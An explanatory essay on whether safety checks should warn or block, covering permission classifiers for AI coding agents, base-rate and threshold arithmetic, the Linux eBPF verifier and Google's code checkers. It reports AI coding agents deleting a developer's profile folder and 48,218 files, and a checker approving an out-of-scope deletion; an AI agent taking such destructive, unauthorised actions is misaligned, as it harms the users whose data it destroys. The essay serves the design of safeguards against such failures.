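# Warning or blocking: which way a safety check should err

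## Warnings, blocks and the two ways a check can be wrong

A safety check is any procedure that sorts actions, requests or programs into acceptable and dangerous. Operating systems run such checks on programs before loading them, hospital software runs them on prescriptions, and AI companies run them on what people ask of a model and on what the model is about to do. Some checks only warn a person about a danger, while others block the action. All of them make mistakes, so a designer has to choose which kind of mistake to prefer when deciding whether doubtful cases go through. Engineers tend to call their choice "conservative" or "safe", whether they let doubtful cases through or stop them.

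In August 2026, for example, a developer described asking for a backup from Claude Code, an AI coding agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. According to that account, in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place, tried to remove that copy, and deleted the developer's whole user profile folder instead.

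A check that stands between the delete command and the disk could hold the command and ask the developer whether to go ahead, or it could block the command and direct the agent to find another way. Anthropic has shipped both designs in Claude Code. The original default, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), was to ask for approval of every file write and shell command. The newer "auto mode" uses a classifier, a second AI model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

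The first design is a warning, an output that informs someone who may still go ahead. The second is a block, an output that itself stops the action, and a check that blocks is a gate. A permission prompt counts as a warning even though the command waits for an answer, because the developer decides whether it runs. The wait still matters. In September 2026 another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A message that only appeared on the screen during the deletion would have been of little use.

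Detecting a danger is separate from deciding how to respond, so the same detector can be used to warn or to block. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes a check on the calls that AI agents make to outside tools. In a test on 35 unsafe and 10 safe calls, the full version detected all 35 unsafe ones. It blocked 29, sent three for review and attached a warning to three. In warn-only mode, the same software still detected all 35 but blocked none. The test cases came with the system, so the results don't show how often it would flag harmless calls in ordinary use.

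A check can miss a dangerous case and let it pass (a false negative), or it can raise a false alarm by marking a harmless case as dangerous (a false positive). If the check is a gate, a false alarm is also called a false block. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of a miss in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. A user asks an agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, without saying whose files. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files and the permission checker approves, although the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. If the checker had stopped the agent from deleting the user's own stale files, that would have been a false block.

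Yang and colleagues turn these into two rates:

- miss rate = out-of-scope actions that the checker approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions
- false-block rate = authorised actions that the checker blocked ÷ all authorised actions

The two rates have different denominators because each describes how the check treats one class of action. Neither rate gives the chance that a particular flag is right. Precision measures that, as the share of actions flagged as dangerous that are in fact dangerous.

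A check is conservative if it errs in the direction that does less damage, given how people or machines use its output, and that can mean either intervening more or intervening less. Anthropic calls Claude Code's old default, which was to ask about every command, "purposefully conservative". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that replaced those questions as "deliberately conservative", in the sense that it treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. Both designs err towards intervening, whereas the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool that looks for bugs in programs without running them, errs towards staying silent. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) discusses a function that tests whether a pointer is null, which suggests that the pointer might be null. A programmer who calls the function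 may know that it never is, "so it is safer not to warn".

### Moving the threshold and improving the check

Many checks estimate how dangerous a case looks and fire when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful cases but also flags more of the harmless ones, and raising it reduces both. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, notes that a detector that flags everything has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, while one that flags nothing scores zero on both. Plotting the two rates for every possible threshold gives a curve between these extremes, called the detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Choosing a threshold is routine in computer security, and Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, tell administrators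 that in most cases reducing one kind of error increases the other.

A better check has a different trade-off curve, so it can miss less without raising more false alarms. Yang and colleagues' experiments show both movement along a curve and a shift to a better one. They had nine AI models judge the same recorded actions under a common procedure, in ten settings, and changing the model mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Miss rates ran from 29% to 87%, and the setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorised ones still missed 29% of the former and blocked 30% of the latter. When they added a statement to each user request setting out which files or services the agent was allowed to touch, the average miss rate across the ten settings fell from 58% to 9% and the false-block rate from 25% to 9%. This improvement came from giving the models more information, rather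 than from making them more or less cautious. The added statements spelled out the rules that defined the right answers, so real users, who write vaguer instructions, should expect smaller gains.

It is sometimes too early to argue about which way a check should err, because the designer may be able to reduce both kinds of error by giving the check better information. But no practical check eliminates both, so the question has to be settled eventually. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a check which is always faster than running an agent's plan in a sandbox must abstain or err on some plan.

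### How often a flag is right

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These would be respectable rates for most detectors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

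Nine flags are right and about 100 are wrong, so one flag in twelve is right. The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are in fact dangerous, which here is one in a thousand. Harmless actions are so numerous that 1% of them swamps 90% of the harmful ones. In symbols, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful actions that the check catches and *f* for the share of harmless actions that it flags, Bayes' theorem gives

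precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

which comes to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. Catching all ten harmful actions would lift this only to 9%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 47%. When danger is rare, precision depends far more on how the check treats harmless cases than on how many harmful ones it finds.

Axelsson worked through the same arithmetic for intrusion detection, software that watches a computer system for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions that each leave a trace in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he believed, though he had not measured it, that nobody would then bother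 to respond to an alarm. He added a piece of security lore, that burglars do best to trip electronic alarms in the daytime, when the guards have grown used to false ones. Hospital researchers have since studied the effect as alert fatigue.

Only one of about 9,891 unflagged actions is harmful, so an action the check doesn't flag is harmless 99.99% of the time. That figure is high mainly because 99.9% of all the actions were harmless to begin with. Still, a developer who sees thousands of unflagged commands run without trouble has good reason to stop reading them, and will probably not be reading when the check misses a command that deletes their home folder.

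### When a gate should block

A precision of one in twelve sounds like a reason not to let such a check block anything. Whether it is one depends on what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a particular action is harmful, *H* the cost of a miss and *B* the cost of a false block. If the gate lets the action run, the expected cost is *pH*. If the gate blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*, since blocking does damage only when the action was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, and rearranging gives the rule:

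block when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the gate should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A 95% threshold is right only if a false block is 19 times as bad as a miss.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades to decide when to treat a patient, which corresponds to blocking an action. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, given that treatment harms healthy patients and delay harms sick ones. Kohn (2009), in the teaching handout *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, compares the same two expected harms and derives the same threshold, which is the harm of needless treatment divided by the sum of that harm and the harm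 of failing to treat.

Among the 10,000 actions, a flagged action has about an 8% chance of being harmful. If *H* = 99*B*, that is well above the 1% threshold, so the gate should block every flagged action, even though eleven blocks in twelve will be false. Blocking them results in about 100 false blocks and one miss, for a total loss of about 199*B*, while letting everything run results in ten misses, for a loss of 990*B*. If *H* = *B*, the loss is about 101*B* with blocking and 10*B* without it, so the agent's owner would do better to switch the gate off.

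The formula assigns no loss to correct decisions. It also needs *p* to be a real frequency, so the estimate must account for the base rate. AI classifiers do not always supply such an estimate. If a model reports 90% confidence in flags that turn out right one time in twelve, a gate that uses that figure as *p* will block far too much at any threshold between 8% and 90%.

The harm from a wrong decision also varies from one action to the next. Failing to stop an agent from overwriting a scratch file does little harm if the file has a backup. The miss in the case of the 48,000 files was much more serious because, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent also damaged the project's version-control repository so badly that nobody could recover the file history. Anthropic reports that a false block in auto mode usually leads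 to one retry, after which the agent finds another way. A false block on an urgent repair to a failing server would do much more harm. A single threshold for every command an agent might run is therefore a compromise.

In Pauker and Kassirer's model, a doctor can treat, hold back, or order a test before deciding. They derived two thresholds between which testing is better than either treating or holding back. Asking the user about a doubtful command is similarly a middle option between allowing and blocking it. But users' accuracy changes as they are asked more often, so the threshold for a warning needs its own calculation.

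### Two opposed rules of thumb

Designers rarely sit down with *p*, *H* and *B*. They work from habits, and two of these contradict each other outright.

**Rule A:** a block should err towards firing, and a warning towards silence.

**Rule B:** a block should fire only when nearly sure, while a warning may fire freely.

Rule A rests on what happens when the check stays silent. If a gate does not fire, the action runs and nobody looks at it again, so the gate should block whatever it is unsure about. A warning leaves the decision to a person, who can catch some of what the check missed but will do so less well after a run of false warnings. Computer security adopted the first half of the rule, on gates, long ago. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among their principles for protecting information: a system should refuse access unless someone has granted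 it. They argued that a mistake that wrongly refuses access is safe because users will quickly notice it, whereas one that wrongly grants access may go unnoticed. The Linux kernel's program verifier applies the idea strictly. Its designers meant it to be sound, so that whatever it declares safe is safe, even though it also rejects some safe programs. The Clang engineers' remark that it is safer not to warn reflects the second half of the rule, on warnings.

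Rule B starts from what happens when the check fires wrongly. No one can correct a false block, because the gate has already made the decision, whereas a false warning takes only a glance to read. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle* disputes Saltzer and Schroeder's hidden assumption that the purpose of a system is to give people information. On that assumption, a refused user is no worse off than before. Once software controls physical things, a refusal can leave a person without control of a machine that is misbehaving. Massacci's example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software of their Boeing 737 Max. Nine seconds later, the software, acting on faulty sensor readings, pushed the aircraft into its dive. The comparison is Massacci's own, and the anti-stall software was not a permission check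 in the ordinary sense.

The same objection applies when a check crashes or times out and gives no verdict. It can then fail closed, stopping the action, or fail open, allowing it. Massacci notes that a catalogue of security measures from the US Department of Homeland Security tells organisations to choose between the two but not how to decide. The coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested fail closed.

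Rule B's tolerance for false warnings has support from practice. Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations set their intrusion detection systems to miss fewer attacks and raise more false alarms, and accept that analysts will spend longer sorting real attacks from harmless traffic. Eight years earlier, Axelsson thought the false-alarm rate was the factor that limited the usefulness of these systems. They differ over how many false alarms analysts can handle before they stop paying attention to real ones, which depends on the analysts and can't be settled by improving the detector.

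For gates, the formula shows that Rule A is right where a miss does much more harm than a false block, and Rule B is right where the reverse holds. Either rule can therefore be right for one gate and wrong for another. The reasons behind the rules also have exceptions. Some false blocks can be corrected, because some gates let the user appeal or override them and an agent may try again. A warning system also doesn't always leave the decision to a person. A reviewer who reads every line of a program will still read the lines that the checker did not flag, but a developer whose coding agent asks only about suspicious commands never sees the others. Those commands run without human review, just as they would if a gate had let them through.

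Warnings pose a further difficulty because the person and the check form one system. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated alarm and a human operator who watch the same process through partly overlapping evidence, as happens on flight decks and in power-plant control rooms. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In the model, that threshold was not the best one for the alarm and operator together, which depended on the operator's workload and way of monitoring. The analysis was theoretical, and it supports neither rule outright because it gives no general reason to raise or lower the threshold. We can learn what people do after a warning, or after a long period without one, only by watching them. Eight cases test both rules, ranging from the Linux kernel's verifier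 through hospital wards and cockpits to the monitors that AI companies run on their own models.

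## The Linux kernel's program verifier: a gate that rejects some safe programs

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the memory, the hardware and every other program, so a bug in it can crash the whole machine. Companies still want to add their own code to it, for instance to filter network traffic or watch for intrusions, but installing a modified kernel across a fleet of servers can take weeks or months. Since 2014 Linux has offered a quicker way called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes. A developer writes a program, usually in C or Rust, and compiles it into simple instructions called bytecode. The running kernel loads the bytecode and executes it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. Each server at Meta runs more than 50 of these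 programs, according to *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025).

Before the kernel loads a program, its verifier examines the paths the program could take. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what it checks. The program may touch only memory that the kernel has made available to it, and must treat the data there as the right type. It must also release any locks it takes, stay within its small share of working memory, and finish. The kernel refuses to load the program unless the verifier can establish all of this. It doesn't repeat the checks when the program runs, so an unsafe program that the verifier wrongly accepts can do serious harm. One verifier bug that Lyu and colleagues found let a user with limited rights take over the root account, which controls the whole machine.

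### Why the verifier has to over-approximate

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever misbehave. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, the same limit applies to any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack.

Illegal writes to memory illustrate the reason. If we add an illegal write to the end of a program that otherwise never makes one, the new program makes that write only if the original finishes. We could therefore use a perfect detector of illegal writes to determine whether any such program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. A checker must sometimes be wrong or fail to reach a verdict, and the kernel rejects a program if the checker can't reach one.

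The theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time. An eBPF program has neither, so exact checking is possible in principle but slow. Sun and Su note in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof* that the exact reasoning needed along a single path is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Lyu and colleagues built a precise checker to test the verifier against, and it took ten seconds on average for programs of only 5 to 30 instructions.

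The verifier instead approximates, tracking a range of possible values for each number in a program, along with any individual bits it can work out. The range must include every value that could occur when the program runs, but it may also include values that never occur, so it is called an over-approximation. If every value in the range is safe, the program is safe too.

The cost of this method shows up even in a tiny program. Suppose *a* is a number between 0 and 7, and the program sets *b* = 7 − *a*. It then reads element *a* + *b* of an array whose eight elements are numbered 0 to 7. The sum is always 7, so the access is safe. An analysis that tracks only ranges computes:

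- *a* lies between 0 and 7
- *b* = 7 − *a* lies between 7 − 7 and 7 − 0, so between 0 and 7
- *a* + *b* lies between 0 + 0 and 7 + 7, so between 0 and 14

All three lines are true, but the second records only the range of *b*, not its connection with *a*, so the third has to allow for both being 7 at once. Since the array has no element 14, the analysis rejects the program.

Real programs run into the same problem. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes up *n* bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − *n*, so the two always fit. The verifier calculates that the second could extend to byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

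A range that is too narrow causes the opposite error. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, in which the verifier combined a new range with an outdated one from an earlier instruction. It could then treat a number as having one exact value when the real value was different. OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

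### What "sound" means depends on the claim

Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, calls an analysis sound if whatever it claims is true. An analysis is complete if it makes the claim whenever the claim would be true. A verifier claims that a program is safe, so a sound verifier has no misses and a complete one has no false blocks.

A bug finder makes a different claim, that a program contains a bug, and this reverses the errors that soundness rules out.

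| What the tool claims | What soundness guarantees | Error that a sound tool can still make |
|---|---|---|
| This program is safe | It never passes an unsafe program | Rejecting a safe program |
| This program has a bug | Every bug it reports is real | Missing a real bug |

In Smaragdakis's words, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A sound verifier accepts only safe programs, so it rejects every unsafe one. Someone who treats each rejection as a bug report will therefore get a report on every unsafe program, along with reports on some safe ones.

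Xie, Naik and colleagues used the word differently in their 2005 paper, *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. They called a bug-detection tool sound if it could find every error of a certain class, which Smaragdakis would call complete. They argued that it makes no sense to ask in general whether soundness is good or bad, because a designer has to weigh the harm from missed bugs against computing time and users' time, including time spent on spurious warnings. They expected sound tools to be adopted where soundness required little extra time or effort, or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. The kernel's verifier belongs to the second group, while many other tools, including some of Google's code checkers, are unsound by design.

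### What false blocks cost developers

Jia and colleagues went through the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 code changes that developers had made because the verifier had rejected a safe program. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that was too complex. The verifier limits how many instructions and branches it will explore, and it rejects any program that exceeds those limits. The developers of BMC, which uses eBPF to speed up the Memcached caching system, had to write seven programs when two would have been enough in principle.

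In another 22 cases, developers reworked their code so the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier would accept. The developers of Cilium, a networking project, wrote one step by hand in assembly language. With the compiler's usual output, the verifier had classified a memory address as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it as an address.

Jia and colleagues looked only for false blocks, so their count can't be used to estimate how often a rejection is wrong. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, gathered 936 candidate reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. In 191 of these, or 81%, the program had a bug. The other 44 programs had correct source code. Developers fixed 18 of those by changing how the code was compiled and 14 by changing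 the environment, and only 12 needed a change to the verifier. This suggests that most rejections are justified, although the sample isn't random, since people post about the rejections that puzzle them and test suites include deliberately faulty programs.

A justified rejection can still waste hours if the developer can't tell what went wrong. In 47% of the cases, the error code was the generic one for an invalid argument, and the most common error message had nine different causes. Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool, bpfix, that reads the verifier's log and points to where the program lost the property the verifier requires. The language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt when given the raw log, and 38 when given bpfix's output. A better explanation reduces the harm from a block, *B* in the earlier formula, without changing which programs the verifier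 blocks.

### Letting developers prove that a program is safe

Some of the false blocks are avoidable. *Prove It to the Kernel* (Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, 2025) presents a way to recover wrongly rejected programs, and Sun (2025) proposed it to the kernel's developers in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it goes back along the path and derives the exact formula for the doubtful value. In the array example, that would be *a* + (7 − *a*) instead of a range from 0 to 14. The kernel then sends out a condition to be checked, here that the formula can never exceed 7.

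A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof. Such solvers contain more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel does not have to trust them because about 5,000 lines of its own code check every step of the proof. Checking takes a single pass, even when the proof was hard to find. The largest proofs, at about 8 megabytes, took around three seconds to check.

With this method, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs (79%) that it had previously rejected. Sun told a kernel maintainer that he had started with 1,588 compiled files and got to 512 by removing files that took the verifier through the same analysis. Because he had collected programs that the verifier rejected, the 79% shows how many rejections the method can reverse. It does not measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs in general.

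A proof improves the check by giving it more information, as the statements of scope did for Yang and colleagues' permission checkers. Xie and colleagues had expected sound tools to develop this way, because a little extra information from the user can turn an undecidable problem into one that a computer solves in time proportional to the program's length.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the new code's proof checker, including faulty algebraic rules and proof steps that it accepted without checking. By forging proofs, they could get the kernel to accept unsafe programs. They then wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof of its soundness. In their tests, Keel rejected the forged proofs and accepted all 1,891 proofs in a set that the old checker had accepted, as well as 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected.

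### Unsafe programs that got through

The verifier is meant to be sound, but it has about 20,000 lines of code that change often. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a tool, Agni, that automatically checks the verifier's range calculations. They ran it on 16 kernel versions and found the calculations sound in the recent ones. But range calculations are only one part of the verifier, and nobody has proved the whole verifier correct.

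Lyu and colleagues tested the verifier by generating random programs and comparing its verdicts with those of their precise checker. Over three months of intermittent running, they found 15 bugs. Three made the verifier accept unsafe programs, and nine made it reject safe ones. Of the other three, one allowed a misuse of certain instructions, and two were faults in the verifier's own memory handling and code.

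The bug that allowed root access came from a shortcut. The verifier skips code when it reaches it again in a state equivalent to one it has already checked. In the researchers' example, a program has two branches that store different values in the same place, and one of the values is always zero. After the branches rejoin, the program uses the stored value to calculate where in memory to write. The verifier checked the write for zero, wrongly treated the other branch as equivalent, and did not check the write for that branch. An attacker could use the unchecked branch to write anywhere in the kernel's memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009* describes a later flaw that could also make the verifier skip paths that were not equivalent.

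The maintainers fixed eight of the 15 bugs quickly. They give security flaws priority over bugs that reject safe programs, and Lyu and colleagues report that the latter often go unattended. This fits Rule A, but leaving false blocks in place can also lead to misses. *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, a 2023 paper, warns that kernel developers have been adding functions that eBPF programs can call to get around the verifier's limits. These functions also bypass its safety guarantees.

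A second check while the program runs could catch some of what the verifier misses. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* describes a system that stops a program if its values leave the ranges that the verifier calculated. The system slows programs by 1.2% on average.

### How far the case supports Rule A

The verifier blocks every program that it can't prove safe, however unlikely the danger, so its threshold in the earlier formula is zero. A low threshold clearly makes sense, because a false block typically takes hours of a developer's time, while a miss can let an attacker take over a machine. But if a miss were 10,000 times as harmful as a false block, the formula would set the threshold at about 0.01%, not zero.

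The stronger argument for demanding proof is that some people who submit programs may be attackers. The formula treats *p* as a frequency, which makes sense for honest mistakes, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. A verifier that wrongly accepts one program in a million offers little protection against someone who can work out which program that is, or who can keep submitting variations until one passes. A sound verifier rejects every unsafe program, however many variations an attacker submits.

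How much this matters depends on who can submit programs. By default, Red Hat Enterprise Linux doesn't let ordinary users load eBPF programs, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45903*, and Jia and colleagues report that eBPF's developers no longer try to support such use. A user with root rights already controls the machine, so for that user the verifier mainly protects against accidents. Accidentally crashing a production server is still much worse than spending an afternoon rewriting a rejected program, but that doesn't mean the verifier must reject every program that has any chance of being unsafe.

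False blocks do little harm here because the kernel rejects a program before it runs, and the author can usually rewrite it and try again. In the array example, the author could write 7 in place of *a* + *b*. Rewriting is harder when the program has to run on other people's machines. Cilium's developers had to change a correct program because some kernel versions still contained a verifier bug. If a customer's kernel refuses to load a security monitor, the machine goes unmonitored, and Massacci's objection to treating refusal as the safe default applies.

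Requiring proof also means stating precisely what to prove. "This access stays inside the array" is precise, but even eBPF had no complete statement of its safety rules. Lyu and colleagues spent about nine engineer-weeks writing a partial one, covering the instructions and 50 of the 455 kernel functions that programs can call. Nobody has a comparable definition of which files a user means when asking a coding agent to delete stale files. A gate that required proof for deletions would block almost all of them, so the designer of a check for the agent has to accept some risk of letting a wrong deletion through.

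## Google's code checkers: review comments and build errors

Google keeps nearly all of its source code, about two billion lines in 2018, in a single repository. Before a change enters the repository, a second engineer reviews it, and automatic checkers scan it for mistakes without running it. These checkers accept code unless they recognise a particular mistake in it, whereas the kernel's verifier rejects any code it cannot prove safe.

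*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's code checkers. A platform called Tricorder runs the checkers on each proposed change and posts their findings as comments in the tool where engineers review code. Error Prone, which Google built on top of the standard Java compiler, can run a check during compilation, when source code is translated into a form that a machine can run.

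Most of the checks look for small, specific patterns. For example, Java programs often turn a 64-bit number into a 32-bit code by shifting the upper half down 32 places and combining it with the lower half, using an operation that gives zero for two equal numbers. If someone later changes the number to a 32-bit one, the program still compiles. But Java ignores a 32-place shift on a 32-bit number, so the program combines the number with itself and always gets zero. A checker can spot this from just the number's type and the size of the shift. Google's engineers fixed 31 instances of the mistake when they turned the check on.

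### Three forms and their admission rules

A finding can reach a programmer as a comment, as a refusal to accept the change, or as a failed build.

| Form | What it does | Which checks qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in code review | Informs the author and the reviewer | Those with less than 10% effective false positives |
| Presubmit check | Stops the change from entering the repository | Basic company-wide checks, plus any that a team adds for its own code |
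| Compiler error | Stops the build | Those with no effective false positives |

Comments have the loosest rule because engineers expect review feedback to be imperfect and weigh it before acting. A check must still be easy to understand, tell the author how to fix the problem, and matter for the quality of the code. Sadowski chose the 10% ceiling somewhat arbitrarily at first, but it matches the cutoff for similar systems at other companies. A Google book chapter on static analysis puts the actual rate across Tricorder at just under 5%. Coverity, a commercial bug finder, aims for less than 20%, according to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a blog post by an engineer who had worked on Google's Closure Compiler.

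Presubmit checks have no single numerical limit. The built-in ones are simple, such as one that refuses a change whose description contains "DO NOT SUBMIT". A team can also require that a change raise no Tricorder findings of a given kind. Teams that do this usually have their own narrow checks that produce no false alarms, often for a small programming language that only they use.

At Google, a check can be a compiler error only if it never rejects correct code, concerns correctness rather than style, and has an easy fix, preferably one that a tool can apply. Before enabling a new error, engineers run the check over the whole repository and fix every existing instance, because otherwise projects that nobody had changed would stop building.

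### When a correct warning counts as false

An effective false positive is a finding after which the developer took no positive action. A correct finding therefore counts as an effective false positive if the developer ignores it, while an incorrect finding does not count if the developer acts on it.

In 2014 the Error Prone team added a check on a text-formatting function that accepts only one kind of placeholder, written %s. The check fired when a programmer supplied more values than the function would use. About once a week, someone reported the finding as wrong because their code had as many placeholders as values. The findings were all correct, because the programmers had used other placeholders, which the function ignored. The team rewrote the message to say that only %s works, and the complaints stopped.

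Before the rewrite, these findings left the bug in place and, like false alarms, took up the reader's time and gave them a reason to distrust the next finding. Google therefore counts such findings as false. A mistaken finding doesn't count as false if the developer makes the suggested change anyway to make the code clearer.

Tricorder puts two buttons on its findings to measure the rate. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a change, and either the reviewer or the author can click "Not useful", which files a bug report with the team that owns the checker. In January 2018, Tricorder analysed about 50,000 changes a day and received more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and 250 "Not useful" clicks a day. If "Not useful" clicks pass 10% for a checker, the Tricorder team disables it until its authors improve it. The team has done this several times but has rarely had to remove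 a checker permanently.

The two daily totals imply that about 5% of clicks were negative, which fits the published overall rate. But clicks don't fully capture the definition, since a developer who ignores a comment has taken no action and doesn't appear in either total. Clicks also don't measure missed bugs, so a checker that finds one bug in a hundred can have an excellent score.

### Why Google shows no compiler warnings

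Compilers traditionally print warnings about suspicious code but still build the program. At Google, the Java and C++ compilers print no warnings because engineers repeatedly found that developers ignored them. Each check now either breaks the build or reports problems during code review.

An author could also ignore a review comment, but the reviewer sees it too. Reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including the automatic ones. An author who disagrees with a finding has to persuade the reviewer, so a review comment is a stronger warning than a line of compiler output.

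Google had learned from FindBugs, an earlier Java bug finder, that it matters where warnings appear. In 2006 Google ran FindBugs every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but only 16% of the warnings led to a fix. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to repair.

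In a third attempt, Google showed the findings in code review and let each developer filter them. It abandoned this attempt in 2011, partly because users had lost confidence in the tool after seeing false positives and partly because colleagues were seeing different findings on the same code. Personal filters also hid faults in the checkers. When Google later removed such filters from its review tool, it learned from engineers' complaints that a C++ style checker had been running on files in another language.

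Facebook, now Meta, saw a sharper contrast with its bug finder, Infer. At first Infer ran overnight on the company's Android code, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. The team then had Infer comment on changes during code review, and the fix rate rose above 70%, although the analysis and its false positive rate stayed the same.

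Developers gave two explanations. A report about old code forced them to drop their current work and recall how the old code worked, and it often reached someone who had never dealt with that code. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the first batch was small. The reports also differed in kind, because testing and complaints have already led to fixes for many of the serious bugs in code that has run for months. Still, that alone can't easily explain a jump from almost nothing to 70%, so precision alone doesn't determine whether people act on a warning.

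### Why this gate needs near certainty

Google's compiler errors follow Rule B for blocks, while the kernel's verifier follows Rule A, because missing a problem has different consequences in each case.

The kernel runs any program its verifier accepts, with no further check, but when Google's compiler accepts a buggy program, tests or a human reviewer may still find the bug. If they miss it, engineers can usually release a corrected version of an online service quickly and at fairly low cost. The programmers are mostly colleagues making honest mistakes, so few are looking for patterns the compiler misses.

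A doubtful check can also appear as a review comment instead of a build error. Suppose a false build error wastes an hour and a missed bug wastes five. With those invented figures, the compiler should block, by the earlier formula, when the chance of a bug exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. But if a review comment would get the bug fixed four times in five, blocking saves only one hour per real bug compared with commenting, and the threshold rises to 50%. The verifier has no such alternative, because nobody reads a comment between when a program loads and when it runs.

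Google's ban on false build errors is stricter than this calculation supports, just as the verifier's proof requirement was stricter than the verifier's own calculation supported. This is probably partly because almost all of Google's engineers use the same compiler, so one bad check can interrupt thousands of them. Sadowski and colleagues also found that developers already tended to ignore static analysis and took any false positive as an excuse to do so.

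Google's practice conflicts with the other half of Rule B, that a warning may fire freely. Google disables a check when more than about one in ten of its warnings are unhelpful. Its review comments err towards silence, as Rule A recommends, and its build errors do so even more strongly. The one exception is for security checks that identify critical problems. According to the Google chapter, reviewers may tolerate a much higher rate of false positives from these.

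### Tools that miss bugs on purpose

Checkers like these miss bugs by design, and Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues argued in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that the field should admit it. They said they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool for mainstream languages that did not deliberately ignore some possible behaviour. The kernel's verifier is easier to make sound because it handles small programs under tight restrictions.

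A few very flexible language features cause the trouble. For example, JavaScript's *eval* function runs text as code. If a tool can't work out what the text will be, a sound analysis has to assume that the code could do anything, including change any data the program can reach. After one such call, the analysis can rule out almost nothing and will warn about nearly every later line. Most tools instead treat the call as if it did nothing.

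The manifesto calls a tool that makes this compromise "soundy". Such a tool allows for every possible behaviour of most language features but ignores a few that experts know about. The manifesto asks researchers to state which features a tool ignores and to measure how much that matters, since a tool that is sound except for *eval* offers little assurance about programs that use *eval* everywhere.

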